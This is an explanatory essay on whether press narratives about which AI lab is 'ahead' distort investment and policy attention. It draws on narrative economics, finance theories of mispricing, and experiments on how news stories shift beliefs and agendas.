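# Do media narratives about leading AI labs distort investment and policy attention?

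## The claim and how it could be tested

News organisations largely cover the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models as a race with one leader. In November 2025, after Google released its Gemini 3 model, Bergen and Purnell wrote in *Google, the sleeping giant in global AI race, now 'fully awake'* (2025) that analysts had declared Google behind for three years, but "Not anymore." By August 2026 Google was in "catch-up mode" again because Anthropic and OpenAI had updated their models, according to The Business Times' *Race to regain AI model supremacy* (2026).

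Other labs have been covered in the same way, and Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* describes an industry whose leader changes every few months. A story such as "Google has fallen behind" is a narrative, a simple explanation of events that people repeat to each other. In the summer of 2026, it seemed to explain a late product, a change of chief at Google's AI division and the departure of two senior engineers all at once. The economist Robert Shiller has argued that narratives can move whole economies.

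The dispute is over whether media coverage of AI labs draws money, researchers and official attention to places they would not have gone on the facts alone. Below, "leading lab" and "laggard" mean companies that journalists describe as ahead or behind, whether or not the description is accurate.

### Four links

The claim that coverage distorts can be broken into four links:

1. Coverage departs from the facts about which labs are ahead.
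2. It changes people's beliefs by more than the facts would.
3. The changed beliefs move capital, researchers and official attention.
4. Those shifts change how much labs spend on safety.

To show that coverage departs from the facts, a researcher needs a measure of who is ahead, and the possible measures disagree. *Google is not losing the AI race, Pichai tells doubters* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that in July 2026 analysts asked whether Google had given up the frontier to OpenAI and Anthropic. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, conceded that its models needed to improve at coding, but the same results showed that its cloud business had grown by 82%. The label "laggard" fits Google's coding models but seems odd given its cloud sales. Many labels also imply a forecast. *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race* (Pejic, 2026) named Anthropic and Google as the two remaining contenders,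 a judgment about the coming years as well as December 2026. Such a ranking can be accurate when published and still mislead anyone who takes it as a prediction. If journalists' rankings turn out to track measured capability closely, this part of the claim fails.

The link from coverage to beliefs depends on a comparison nobody can observe directly, between what readers think after the coverage and what they would have thought had they seen only the test scores, revenues and release dates. The link fails if readers discount headlines, or if the readers who matter already know more than the reporters do. It can hold even when every article is accurate, because ten true articles about one product launch contain little more information than one but may leave a reader far more impressed. For officials, the effect may be agenda-setting, in which coverage changes which issues people think about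 rather than their opinions on them. A legislator who reads every week about who is winning may call hearings on how to win without having changed their mind about any company.

Beliefs do not always move money or people. An investor who buys existing shares pays another investor, not the lab, which gets cash when it sells new shares, borrows or signs up a customer. Some buyers also hedge. Axios found corporate technology teams avoiding long commitments to any one model, and quoted an investor who had put money into both OpenAI and Anthropic. Media narratives are more likely to affect a private company's fundraising. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reported that OpenAI had cut its target from $30 billion, at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, to no more than $20 billion at $1.25 trillion, after investors showed less interest than it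 expected. Unflattering coverage may have contributed, but so may large losses and higher interest rates, which would have deterred investors regardless of coverage.

Media narratives could affect safety through race dynamics, the pressure on competing developers to move faster and spend less on safety because rivals might get ahead, but the direction of the effect is not obvious. A lab widely seen as behind might shorten its safety testing to catch up, while one seen as the leader can raise money more cheaply and so afford more testing, though it may also feel pressure from rivals close behind. The Business Times reported that in April 2026 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin urged hundreds of staff at Google DeepMind, the company's AI lab, to move faster as Anthropic pulled ahead with a new model. That is racing pressure, but the report does not connect it to safety spending, and Anthropic's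 model would have worried Brin even without press coverage.

Each of these links can fail while the others hold, and the consequences depend on which one fails. If journalists rank the labs correctly, their coverage could still feed a race, but more accurate journalism would not slow it down. If coverage misdirects investment but safety budgets stay the same, the harm is an ordinary economic one, borne mostly by investors. Evidence for one link is also only weak evidence for the next. For example, an experiment showing that headlines shift readers' opinions does not show whether pension funds sold shares as a result.

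### Three readings of one pattern

If newspapers begin to call a lab the leader in the same month that its parent company's share price rises, there are three possible explanations, and each implies a different path for the price afterwards.

All three depend on fundamental value, which is what an asset is worth given the profits it can reasonably be expected to earn. If a share will pay $5 a year forever and investors require a 5% return, its fundamental value is $5 ÷ 0.05, or $100.

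On one reading, the coverage carries true information that investors had not taken into account, perhaps that the lab has won a large customer. If that customer raises the expected payment from $5 to $5.20, the fundamental value becomes $104, and the price should go to about $104 and stay there.

Another possibility is reverse causality, in which prices or events shape the coverage. One example is Deccan Chronicle's *Google Goes From Laggard To Leader as it Pulls Ahead of OpenAI*, a Reuters story from February 2026. In the body, "laggard to leader" describes the stock market standing of Google's parent, Alphabet, whose shares had gained about 36% since the start of October. A headline drawn from a price rise cannot have caused that rise. If coverage only reflects prices, it follows them and does not help to predict them. A single event, such as the release of a strong model, may also drive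 both, with the articles appearing after the price change because they take longer to write.

On the remaining reading, coverage distorts by moving the price more than the news justifies. This is overreaction, and the usual sign of it is a later reversal. For example, the price goes to $110 when the news justified $104, then drifts back. Where no daily price exists, the sign to look for is misallocation, which means money or people going where they produce less than they would elsewhere. If coverage leads a fund to put $1 billion into the leading lab and earn 3% a year, when the laggard would have earned it 8%, the coverage costs the fund $50 million a year.

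These signatures can be ambiguous, especially in AI. A reversal is evidence of overreaction only if no fresh news explains it, and AI news arrives constantly. Google rose and then fell in the coverage between November 2025 and August 2026, but investors and reporters may have been right on both dates, since its rivals released new models in between. A lasting price change doesn't prove that the coverage was informative either, because a mistake can last for years. The readings can also be true together. Pejic argues that a poor stock-market valuation would leave OpenAI with comparatively little cash and also damage the story told about it. In that case the price would affect the coverage, which may then affect the next price.

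### Measuring a price reaction

The standard tool for telling these readings apart is the event study, which measures how prices moved in a short window around a dated piece of news. For example, Alphabet's shares fell 4.4% on 16 July 2026 after a report of a delay in its AI work, according to the German market report *Dämpfer für Alphabet-Aktie* (2026). Researchers often quote such moves in basis points, or hundredths of one percent, so this was a fall of 440 basis points.

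Part of any such move belongs to the market as a whole. The part that the market does not explain is the abnormal return. To estimate it, a researcher takes several months of earlier prices and works out how the share normally moves with the market, then subtracts the expected move from the actual one:

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Here β is the share's usual sensitivity to the market and α is its average drift when the market is flat. If β were 1.1, α zero and the market down 1% on the day, the expected move would be −1.1%, and a fall of 4.4% would leave an abnormal return of −3.3%. The correction can also make a gain larger. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reported that the company's shares closed their first day of trading 17% above the offer price while US share indexes hit seven-month lows, so the raw figure probably understates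 how well they did against the market. But a newly listed share has no earlier prices from which to estimate β, so any correction is rough.

An event study assumes that only one thing happened in the window, so it cannot separate the effects of two events that overlap. Anthropic's shares rose from about $82 to more than $110 in the week to 1 December 2026. Pejic attributes the rise to news that the company's models might have broken some encryption standards and to its inclusion in a large stock index. Funds that track an index have to buy the shares in it whatever they think of the company, so the part of the rise caused by their purchases is not evidence of anyone's beliefs.

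Detecting an overreaction is harder than detecting a reaction, because the researcher has to follow the price for weeks or months afterwards. If a share's daily moves have a standard deviation of 2%, random movement over 60 trading days has a standard deviation of about 2% × √60, or roughly 15%, which is too large to detect a reversal of three percentage points from a single event. Averaging over 100 independent events reduces the noise to about 1.5%, at which point a three-point reversal begins to be detectable. But AI news concerns a handful of companies and comes in bursts, so a hundred headlines may amount to twenty independent events or fewer.

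### Which labs have a share price

An event study also needs a company with traded shares. According to Pejic, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google dominated the most advanced models until recently. Meta and SpaceX, the rocket company that owns the Grok model, also build their own models, while Microsoft and Amazon rely heavily on models from other companies. The position at the start of December 2026 was as follows.

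| Company | Models | Can the public buy shares? |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini | Yes, through its parent, Alphabet |
| Anthropic | Claude | Yes, on Nasdaq since 19 November 2026 |
| OpenAI | GPT, used in ChatGPT | No |
| Meta | Llama | Yes |
| SpaceX | Grok | Yes, on Nasdaq since 12 June 2026 |

Anthropic's listing was the largest ever, raising $81.3 billion at $83 a share, compared with the $75 billion SpaceX raised in June (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). OpenAI's finance chief told staff in August that the company would list in 2027, or sooner if growth held (Dina, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*, 2026). By 1 December, OpenAI expected to list in the first half of 2027, EconoTimes reported.

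For almost all of the time since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, two of the three labs that coverage most often ranked had no public share price. Their valuations came from private fundraising rounds months apart, which can't show a reaction over a day or two. Anyone studying how investors responded to news about OpenAI has had to look at companies tied to it. Deccan Chronicle lists two of these: Microsoft, which owns 27% of OpenAI, and Oracle, whose order book of more than $500 billion depends largely on it. The Japanese investment group SoftBank is another big backer. These companies' share prices are a weak measure of the response. If a stake in OpenAI makes up a tenth of a company's worth, a 10% change in OpenAI's value moves that company's shares by only 1%, which is well within normal daily variation.

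Most of the listed labs have the same problem. Alphabet earns most of its money from advertising. Ruwitch (2026), in *It's SpaceX's first day on the stock market*, calls SpaceX a "rocket and AI company", and its share price reflects both businesses. Anthropic is the exception because it does little besides AI, but at the start of December 2026 its shares had traded for barely two weeks, too short a time for a reversal to show. The Chinese company DeepSeek had no listed shares when its open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, drew worldwide attention in January 2025, so researchers studying that episode have to use the share prices of other firms, above all the chipmaker Nvidia.

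## Theories of how stories spread and move prices

Media coverage of AI labs can distort investment only if a story reaches many people and then moves prices, even though better-informed investors could profit by pushing prices back. The theory of how stories spread is recent and comes largely from Robert Shiller. The theories of why prices stay wrong come from finance, and some are decades older.

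### Stories as a cause of booms and slumps

In *Narrative Economics*, his presidential address to the American Economic Association, Shiller (2017) argued that people repeat narratives because they stir others' emotions or seem to serve the teller's interests. A narrative may be true, but it usually spreads without anyone having researched it. Shiller cited a survey in which individual investors had talked to an average of 20 people about a typical investment, while only 23% had done any analysis of their own.

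Shiller argued that a story may sometimes cause a recession. Economists usually explain recessions by feedback, in which people spend less because others are already spending less, but in his view feedback cannot explain why a recession began. In the working-paper version of *Narrative Economics* (2017), he suggested that the US depression of 1920–21 was in large part a consumer boycott. Newspapers had spread stories about "profiteers" who overcharged the public after the First World War, and many shoppers put off buying because they expected prices to fall back to their 1913 level.

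Another of Shiller's examples is the Laffer curve, the idea that tax revenue falls once tax rates rise above a certain level. The economist Arthur Laffer supposedly drew it on a napkin at a Washington dinner in 1974, but the story took off only after Jude Wanniski, an editorial writer at the Wall Street Journal, published it in 1978. Newspaper mentions peaked in 1981, the first year of Ronald Reagan's tax-cutting presidency. In *Review of "Narrative Economics"* (2021), the historian of economics Yann Giraud thinks that Shiller misread this case. He points out that Wanniski was active in conservative think tanks and used his connections to win over Reagan's economic staff, so the curve owed its success to a campaign as well as to a good anecdote. Stories about AI labs may also owe their spread partly to promotion, because the labs' executives and investors gain when journalists call their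 company the leader.

The main weakness of Shiller's theory is reverse causality, and he acknowledged that causation might run entirely from events to stories. Experiments in marketing, journalism and philanthropy show that individuals respond to stories, but he knew of no controlled experiment showing that stories cause economic fluctuations. In the working paper he called the problem "not insurmountable", but in his 2019 book he conceded that there was "no final proof of causality", a line quoted in a review published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. The reviewer added that one can always find some narrative that fits the events.

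Flynn and Sastry (2024), in *The Macroeconomics of Narratives*, tried to get around this problem with data on individual companies. They measured how optimistic the language was in US listed companies' annual reports and earnings calls, and found that optimistic companies increased hiring by 3.6 percentage points more than pessimistic ones. (Flynn and Sastry (2025), in *How Animal Spirits Affect the Economy*, put the figure at 2.6.) The optimistic companies went on to have worse profits and share returns, and their managers' sales forecasts proved too high, which suggests that the optimism did not come from private good news. The effect on hiring was similar when a company's optimism changed because its chief executive had died, fallen ill or retired. This is fairly good evidence that a story can affect real spending without carrying information. But the stories were the companies' own, so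 it is only indirect evidence about the press.

Critics also doubt that researchers in the field are all studying the same thing. In *Narratives in economics*, Roos and Reccius (2021) found that many researchers who try to measure narratives only count how often a topic comes up. Roos and Reccius would reserve the term for a story that makes sense of events, arises within a social group and suggests what the group should do. According to *Identifying economic narratives in large text corpora* (2025), the definition "remains fragmented". That paper treats a claim about cause and effect as the core of any narrative.

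The claim "Google has fallen behind" would pass these stricter tests because it offers a cause and implies that investors should sell and engineers should leave, whereas a rise in the number of articles mentioning Google would not.

### The epidemic model

To describe how a story spreads, Shiller borrowed a model that Kermack and McKendrick published in 1927 to explain epidemics of disease. It divides a population into the share who have not yet picked up the story (S), the share who are telling it (I) and the share who have lost interest in it (R). Three equations describe how people move between the groups:

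dS/dt = −cSI

dI/dt = cSI − rI

dR/dt = rI

S and I are multiplied because new tellers come from meetings between people who have not picked up the story and people who tell it. The contagion rate c is how often these meetings produce a new teller. The recovery rate r is the fraction of tellers who lose interest in each period.

Factoring the second equation gives dI/dt = I(cS − r), so the number of tellers grows as long as S is above r/c. Shiller (2019), in slides for his book *Narrative Economics*, gave an example with c = 0.5, r = 0.05 and one person in a million telling the story at the start. Here r/c is 0.1, so the number of tellers grows until 90% of people have picked up the story.

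To find how many are telling it at that point, divide the second equation by the first, which gives dI/dS = −1 + (r/c)/S. Integrating from the start, when S is almost 1, gives

I = 1 − S + (r/c) ln S

At S = 0.1 this is 1 − 0.1 + 0.1 × (−2.30), or about 0.67, so at the peak about 67% of people are telling the story and about 23% have already dropped it.

With these numbers, the story takes about 20 periods to spread from one person in a million to one in a hundred, but only about 15 more to reach its peak. Shiller concluded that by the time the public notices such an epidemic, its cause may be well in the past.

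How far a story spreads depends on the ratio c/r, which epidemiologists call the reproduction number. It is roughly the number of people one teller converts while the story is still new to almost everyone. At 10, as in the example, nearly everybody hears the story in the end. At 1.4 about half do, and below 1 it fades out. The equations do not include the story's accuracy, and Shiller concluded that an idea's lasting influence is evidence of its contagion, not its correctness. True and false stories can follow the same curve, so we cannot use a good fit to the model to judge whether coverage informs people or misleads them.

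Shiller also argued that in a bubble, rapid price increases make people more eager to repeat the stories that justify them, which brings in more buyers. In the model, c would rise with the price. If this holds for AI labs, a headline prompted by a price rise, like the one about Alphabet going from laggard to leader, could still help cause the next rise. Evidence that coverage follows prices therefore doesn't refute Shiller, although it is also what one would expect if coverage had no effect on prices.

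### DeepSeek on Bluesky

Huynh, Tian and Rodríguez (2026), in *Group Dynamics of Engagement with AI Topics on Bluesky*, fitted a version of this model to discussion on the social network Bluesky of DeepSeek's release of its R1 AI model in January 2025. They identified 17 communities, six related to AI and eleven to academic disciplines, mostly from "starter packs", which are lists of accounts that users recommend to newcomers. They recorded who followed whom and collected posts containing "deepseek" or "deep seek" from 1 January to 1 March 2025. They counted a user as a teller for 24 hours after each such post.

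Their main change to the model was to let people pick up the story either from accounts they followed or directly from outside news. To estimate the direct route, they took users who followed nobody posting about DeepSeek at the time, and compared how often these users started posting on 27 January with the estimated rate of outside influence in a quiet period. They then chose the rate of spread through the network that made the model match the number of active users. They estimated this rate separately for successive periods of at least a day, and converted it into a reproduction number that accounts for how densely each group was connected.

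Eleven groups had enough data for a reliable fit. Their direct response was 18.9 to 505 times the quiet rate, and their reproduction number at peak activity ranged from 0.744 to 1.806. Groups with a larger direct response did not consistently have a higher reproduction number, as a selection of the groups shows.

| Group | Direct response (multiple of quiet rate) | Reproduction number at peak | Share of members who posted |
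|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-AI activists | 111.7 | 1.806 | 19.8% |
| Computer science | 77.5 | 1.456 | 9.7% |
| General AI interest | 52.0 | 1.427 | 21.1% |
| AI research | 18.9 | 1.367 | 10.7% |
| Anti-AI activists | 109.6 | 1.084 | 16.0% |
| Economics | 341.6 | 1.034 | 5.1% |
| Genetics and biotechnology | 76.1 | 0.744 | 2.0% |

Pro-AI and anti-AI activists responded almost equally strongly to the news, but the story spread much further among the supporters of AI, whose activity peaked 2.9 days after 27 January, compared with 1.4 days for the opponents. About half of the gap between the two groups' reproduction numbers comes from the shape of the pro-AI group's network, and the rest from its members' greater readiness to pass the story on. If investors differ in the same way, a story that a lab has pulled ahead would spread furthest among people already inclined to buy, but the study did not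 cover investors.

Each of these peak numbers describes conditions during one short window, and those conditions soon changed, so the peaks don't measure total reach. In Shiller's simple model, a reproduction number that stayed at 1.806 would eventually carry the story to about 73% of a population, yet only 19.8% of the pro-AI activists posted about DeepSeek. The general AI group had a lower peak, but a slightly larger share of it posted.

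The estimates are also rough. Huynh and colleagues reported no margins of error, and their model counts users who return to the subject as new participants, which overstated the number of people in the general AI group by a factor of 2.39. This may have inflated the reproduction numbers too, so small differences between groups mean little. Their keyword search measures a topic in Roos and Reccius's sense, because it counted a post calling DeepSeek overrated the same as one announcing that China had caught up.

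The study's dates may matter more than its reproduction numbers. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January. The groups closest to AI posted slightly more soon afterwards, but most others were silent until 27 January, when DeepSeek's app had overtaken ChatGPT at the top of Apple's US chart and technology shares fell sharply. In ten of the eleven groups, posting peaked 1.3 to 1.6 days later, so most of the posts came too late to have caused the fall.

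The week's delay is consistent with both sides of the dispute. The press may have told investors something true that specialists already knew, in which case coverage made prices more accurate, though late. Or investors may have ignored the technical facts until somebody attached an alarming story to them, and then reacted to the story. To decide between these explanations, we would have to judge how much R1 should have changed the value of other companies, which we can't determine from posting data.

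Attention to an AI story does not always fade. Between January 2025 and August 2026, posts about DeepSeek, Grok, Gemini and ChatGPT rose and fell around particular events. Posts about Anthropic's Claude climbed in early 2026, before either of the Claude events that the researchers tracked, and stayed high. The basic epidemic model cannot produce that pattern, but Shiller discusses a variant that can, in which people who have lost interest in a story can pick it up again.

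### Investors who trade on noise

A story can spread widely without moving a price. Milton Friedman and Eugene Fama argued that if badly informed investors push a share above its fundamental value, better-informed ones will sell it until the price falls back, and the badly informed will lose money and leave the market. Sellers who don't own the share can sell short, which means borrowing shares, selling them and buying them back later, ideally for less.

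*Noise Trader Risk in Financial Markets* (De Long, Shleifer and colleagues, 1990) showed why this correction can fail. Its "noise traders" are badly informed investors who trade on worthless signals as if these gave them an edge. Suppose that enthusiastic readers have pushed a share worth $100 up to $110, and a fund sells it short. If enthusiasm then pushes the price to $130 and the fund's clients want their money back, the fund loses $20 a share despite being right about the share's value. A fund that understands this risk will bet only a little, so the price can stay wrong.

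Their model has two assets with identical, certain payouts, so that both have a fundamental value of 1. The price of the one that noise traders misjudge is

price = 1 + μ(ρ − ρ*)/(1 + i) + μρ*/i − 2γμ²σ²/[i(1 + i)²]

Here μ is the share of noise traders among investors, ρ is how much they currently overestimate next period's price, and ρ* and σ² are the mean and variance of that error over time. γ is investors' dislike of risk and i is the interest rate. The second term reflects the noise traders' current mood, the third reflects their usual optimism, and the last is the discount that all investors demand because the mood may change before they sell.

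If μ = 0.4, i = 5%, γ = 1, the average error is 0.01, the current error is 0.11 and the standard deviation σ is 0.1, the price is 1 + 0.04 + 0.08 − 0.06 = 1.06. This is 6% too high, although everyone knows what the asset will pay. If σ doubles to 0.2, the last term quadruples to 0.23 and the price drops to about 0.89. Enthusiasm that varies this much can therefore leave an asset underpriced, and if journalists name a new leading lab every few months, this could lower the prices of all the labs.

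De Long and colleagues' theory assumes that noise traders' errors affect the whole market. If errors about different companies are unrelated and each company is small, a better-informed investor can bet against many of these errors at once, the risks largely cancel out, and prices return to fundamental value. A mistaken belief about one minor AI company should therefore not last, but a mistaken belief that AI will transform every industry could. Mistaken beliefs about Alphabet or Nvidia could perhaps last too, because these companies are too large for an investor to treat as one small bet among hundreds.

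If the theory is right, prices pushed up by noise should eventually come back down. The economist Paul Tetlock tested this prediction using a newspaper column. It would count against the theory if prices moved on widely read articles that contained no new facts and, on average, did not move back. It would also count against the theory if such moves reversed just as much where short selling was cheap and safe as where it was risky, because in the theory the risk of betting against the crowd keeps prices wrong.

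### Forecasts that overshoot

Pedro Bordalo, Nicola Gennaioli and Andrei Shleifer developed the theory of diagnostic expectations, which describes people who overreact to real news, whereas noise traders can be wrong for no reason. The theory builds on a finding by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky that people judge how likely something is by its resemblance to a typical case and neglect how common it is. A fast-growing lab looks like the next Google, so people overestimate the chance that it is.

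The theory reduces this to one formula:

forecast = E_t + θ(E_t − E_{t−1})

E_t is the forecast a person using all available information correctly would make now, and E_{t−1} is the forecast the same person would have made a period earlier. The number θ measures how far people overshoot, with zero meaning no overshoot.

Suppose good news about a lab justifies raising the forecast of its revenue next year from $30 billion to $40 billion, and θ is 0.5. People then forecast 40 + 0.5 × (40 − 30), or $45 billion. If investors value the lab at ten times its expected revenue, its value rises from $300 billion to $450 billion, when the news justified $400 billion. Next period, if there is no fresh news, E_t and E_{t−1} are both 40, so the forecast returns to $40 billion and the lab's value falls by 11% without any bad news.

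By the same formula, if the justified forecast falls from $40 billion to $30 billion, people expect $25 billion. Investors would overvalue a lab that journalists had just started calling the leader and undervalue one they had just stopped calling the leader, even if the journalists were right both times. Of the theories here, this one is the most compatible with accurate reporting, because the error lies in how readers respond.

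The theory also predicts that results should, on average, fall short of forecasts after large upward revisions and beat them after large downward ones, which researchers can check without looking at prices. In the example, the published forecast rises from $30 billion to $45 billion and the lab then misses it by $5 billion. If results showed no such pattern over many revisions, θ would be zero and the theory would fail. If companies tended to beat forecasts that analysts had just raised, analysts would be reacting too little, and more coverage might improve their forecasts. The managers Flynn and Sastry studied, who wrote optimistically and then missed their own sales forecasts, look somewhat like people with a positive θ, but they were judging their own companies and had other reasons to sound confident.

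### When pessimists cannot bet

Edward Miller argued in 1977 that when investors disagree about what a company is worth and the doubters cannot sell it short, only the optimists' opinions affect the price. This can happen even if no one misreads the news. A fund that thinks a private lab such as OpenAI is overvalued has no practical way to short the lab before it lists its shares, and can only decline to invest.

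Suppose that 100 funds consider investing in a private lab. Their estimates of its value are spread evenly between $0.5 trillion and $1.5 trillion, with an average of $1 trillion, and the lab has 20 equal stakes to sell, one to a fund. It can sell all of them at a valuation of up to about $1.3 trillion, the estimate of the twentieth most optimistic fund. If the estimates are instead spread evenly between zero and $2 trillion, the average is the same but the highest possible valuation rises to about $1.6 trillion. Coverage could therefore raise a lab's valuation without making investors more optimistic on average if it made them disagree more, as dramatic articles on both sides would.

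Miller's argument requires both disagreement and limits on short selling, and evidence from listed shares supports it. Boehme, Danielsen and Sorescu (2006) noted in *Short-Sale Constraints, Differences of Opinion, and Overvaluation* that earlier tests had looked at only one of the two conditions. They found significant overvaluation in shares subject to both at once.

The main counterargument is that sensible investors know that the pessimists are missing. A fund in a competitive round can work out that winning would mean other funds valued the lab less, and lower its bid. Bai, Chang and Wang (2006), in *Asset Prices Under Short-Sale Constraints*, modelled a market of fully rational investors and found effects on price in both directions. If the investors who cannot sell short only wanted to reduce their risk, the price rises. If they had private information, the price no longer reflects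 it, and other investors become less certain about the asset, which pushes the price down. Which effect is stronger for a private AI lab depends on whether its doubters have private information.

Miller and De Long's group reach opposite conclusions about private companies. In *The Economic Consequences of Noise Traders*, an earlier version of their paper, De Long, Shleifer and colleagues (1987) argued that a company may become more valuable by going private because its price is then no longer exposed to swings in market sentiment. In Miller's account, staying private keeps critics out of the market, so enthusiasts set the price.

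Listings by AI labs can test Miller's argument. If he is right, a lab's value should tend to fall relative to similar companies once short selling becomes easy, and it should fall most where opinions differed most. If the most disputed labs hold their value after that point, his argument does not explain their valuations. Anthropic's shares have risen since its listing, but this is only weak evidence against his argument. Few shares are usually available to borrow so soon after a listing, because early investors and staff typically have to wait months before they can sell.

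## Experiments on how news and stories change beliefs

Shiller's theory lacks a controlled experiment on a whole economy, and nobody can run one, but researchers can test whether a story changes its readers' beliefs by randomly assigning who reads what. Events and prices then cannot determine who sees which story, so reverse causality is not a problem.

### Explanations and forecasts

The 2021-2022 surge in US inflation suited this kind of test because newspapers were offering several explanations for it at once. For *Narratives about the Macroeconomy*, Andre, Haaland and colleagues (2026) ran three online experiments on American households in the spring and early summer of 2022.

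In April, some participants read that prices had risen because of pent-up demand, as households spent money they had saved during the pandemic. Others read that an energy crisis had raised prices, and a control group read no explanation. Both accounts quoted real economists, and neither mentioned future prices. Everyone then forecast inflation for the next 12 months. In June, the researchers compared the energy account with one that blamed low interest rates. The US central bank had already raised rates by then, so anyone who accepted this account had a reason to expect inflation to fall.

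Another experiment in April tested whether a narrative changes how people respond to later news. Participants read that either government spending or the energy crisis had pushed up prices. They then saw one economist's forecast that government spending would rise by 6% over the next year, or another's that it would fall by 4%.

| Participants | Comparison | Difference in expected inflation (percentage points) |
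|---|---|---|
| 2,397, in three groups | Pent-up demand account against no account | −0.71 |
| The same survey | Energy account against no account | −0.02 |
| 1,069 | Low interest rate account against energy account | −0.40 |
| 498 | Forecast of rising against falling spending, after the spending account | +1.79 |
| 479 | The same two forecasts, after the energy account | +0.34 |

The control group in the first survey expected inflation of 8.3%, so the pent-up demand account lowered forecasts by roughly a twelfth. Most of that effect remained a day later. The energy account had no detectable effect, perhaps because Russia had invaded Ukraine six weeks earlier and most people had already factored in energy prices. If so, a narrative matters most when it is new to the reader, and the first articles to call Google a laggard would have changed more minds than later ones.

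The spending experiment is the most relevant to AI. Both groups believed the spending forecasts, but only people who had read that spending caused inflation changed their inflation forecasts by a detectable amount. Suppose two investors learn that a lab is building a large data centre. The first thinks labs lead because of computing power, and the second thinks they lead because of better researchers. If investors behave like these households, only the first will value the lab more highly. An event study of the articles that spread these explanations would miss the effect, because prices would move only when the lab announced its data centre.

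Some participants may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted, but at most 11% in any of the three experiments guessed its purpose. A more important limit is that a change in belief is not necessarily a distortion. US consumer prices rose 4.9% in the year after the first survey, so the pent-up demand account moved forecasts closer to what happened.

### What people remember and what they cannot discard

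In *Stories, Statistics, and Memory*, Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann (2022) studied how long such effects last. They asked participants to guess whether a randomly chosen review of an invented product was positive, and more accurate guesses earned a better chance of winning $30. For one product, participants saw a statistic, such as that 4 of 13 sampled reviews were positive. For another, they read a single review that described the reviewer's experience in a few sentences, such as a diner's account of stale fish and a rude waiter. For a third, they received no extra information.

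A single review with a diner's account and a count of many reviews can be equally informative. Participants knew that every possible share of positive reviews was equally likely, so the best guess of that share after seeing k positive reviews out of n is about (k + 1)/(n + 2). One negative review gives 1/3, and 4 positive reviews out of 13 give 5/15, which is also 1/3. The diner's account may add some information, so the researchers recorded each guess immediately and asked again a day later. Participants received no new information in between, so any change had to come from memory.

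In the published version, *Stories, Statistics, and Memory* (2024), a statistic's effect on beliefs faded by 73% within a day, while a story's faded by 32%. The working paper attributes most of this gap to outright forgetting. Participants failed to recall the statistic in 73% of cases and the story in 39%, and among those who remembered what they had seen, the gap almost disappeared. The gap widened as the number of products rose from one to three and then to six, because statistics about different products are easy to confuse.

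AI news seems likely to cause this sort of confusion. A reader may see dozens of test scores for models with similar names, but few stories about a founder urging his staff to catch up with a rival. Investors who keep the scores in a spreadsheet should be less affected, since they can look them up.

A story can also influence people even after they learn that it is irrelevant. Musolff, Roth and Zimmermann (2026), in *Learning From False Stories*, asked 1,500 online participants to estimate what share of analysts had a positive view of each of four invented companies. With no information, the best estimate was 50%. Participants then saw one analyst's recommendation, alone or with a short supporting story. Later they learned whether the recommendation was about that company or an unrelated one.

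If the information was about an unrelated company, participants should have returned to an estimate of 50%. When they had seen only a recommendation, they ended about 1 percentage point away from 50%. When they had also seen a story, they ended 4.2 points away and were more confident in their estimates. About a third of the extra effect appeared among people who said the story had not influenced them.

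This is the clearest experimental evidence of distortion, because readers should not have changed their beliefs at all. The error was only a few points, though, and it disappeared when the researchers rewrote the stories in neutral language. If a report that a lab had dropped to third place on a test turned out to be wrong, it might therefore do little lasting damage if it was written plainly, but more if it vividly described a humiliated company.

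### A real front page

Participants in these studies read short texts inside a survey. In *Experimental Evidence on the (Limited) Influence of Reputable Media Outlets*, Anand, King and colleagues (2025) worked with Focus Online, a large German news site, to run four experiments with about 15,200 of its readers between December 2022 and October 2023. The experiments covered crime, unemployment, renewable energy and the gender pay gap. Volunteers browsed what looked like the site's usual home page, where the researchers had placed either a true story or a false one. The volunteers then answered three questions and learned the truth.

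In the crime experiment, 68.5% of readers who saw the true story knew afterwards that crime was falling, compared with 35.2% of those who saw the false story, a gap of 33.3 percentage points. The same stories still produced a gap of 23.7 points when they ran in the site's advertising space under the name of an unknown outlet. If AI news works in the same way, a lab that paid for its own account of who is ahead could have much of the influence on readers that a journalist has.

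Readers' attitudes and policy preferences did not change detectably on any of the four topics. People who had just read that crime was rising felt no less safe walking after dark than those who had read the opposite, and were no more likely to support facial recognition in public places. Together with the inflation experiments, this suggests that news changes what people believe and expect more easily than what they want. An investor can act on a changed forecast alone, but a legislator who now believes that a Chinese lab has taken the lead may still want the same laws as before.

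The effects on knowledge may also be short-lived. Readers answered the questions immediately after seeing a single page, and most of the stories relied on statistics, which people forget quickly.

### Agenda-setting

Agenda-setting, in which news coverage makes people pay more attention to an issue, does not require their opinions to change. Coverage of the AI race could reach legislators directly or through voters who raise it with them. Agenda-setting is hard to prove because editors choose subjects their readers already care about, so when newspapers and voters are interested in the same issues, it isn't obvious which influenced the other.

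*How the news media activate public expression and influence national agendas* (King, Schneer and White, 2017) reports 35 experiments run between October 2014 and March 2016. The researchers persuaded 48 news outlets, most of them small, to let them randomize when articles were published, and chose 11 policy areas, including immigration, climate and jobs. For each experiment, two to five outlets agreed on a subject within one of these areas and each prepared an article about it. The researchers then picked two consecutive weeks in which they expected no big news on the subject and tossed a coin to decide in which week the articles would appear. They counted Twitter posts about the whole policy area.

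On average, the outlets published about three more articles in the chosen weeks than in the comparison weeks. Americans wrote 13,166 more posts about the policy area over those weeks, equal to 62.7% of a normal day's posts, or 10.4% of a normal week's. The effect was strongest on the first day and was gone by the sixth.

This experiment is the strongest causal evidence for agenda-setting because the coin toss rules out the possibility that public interest prompted the articles, and because the outlets published genuine journalism and promoted it as usual. Unlike participants in a survey experiment, who answer alone, readers could pass a story on to people who had never seen the article, so the result includes the kind of spread that Shiller's epidemic model describes.

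The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. King and colleagues stopped collecting data once their results reached statistical significance, which tends to exaggerate an effect, and they noted that a rough confidence interval would run from about zero to twice their estimate. Many of the outlets were left-leaning magazines, such as The Nation and Truthout. The researchers also deliberately chose quiet weeks, whereas big AI releases seldom come in quiet weeks.

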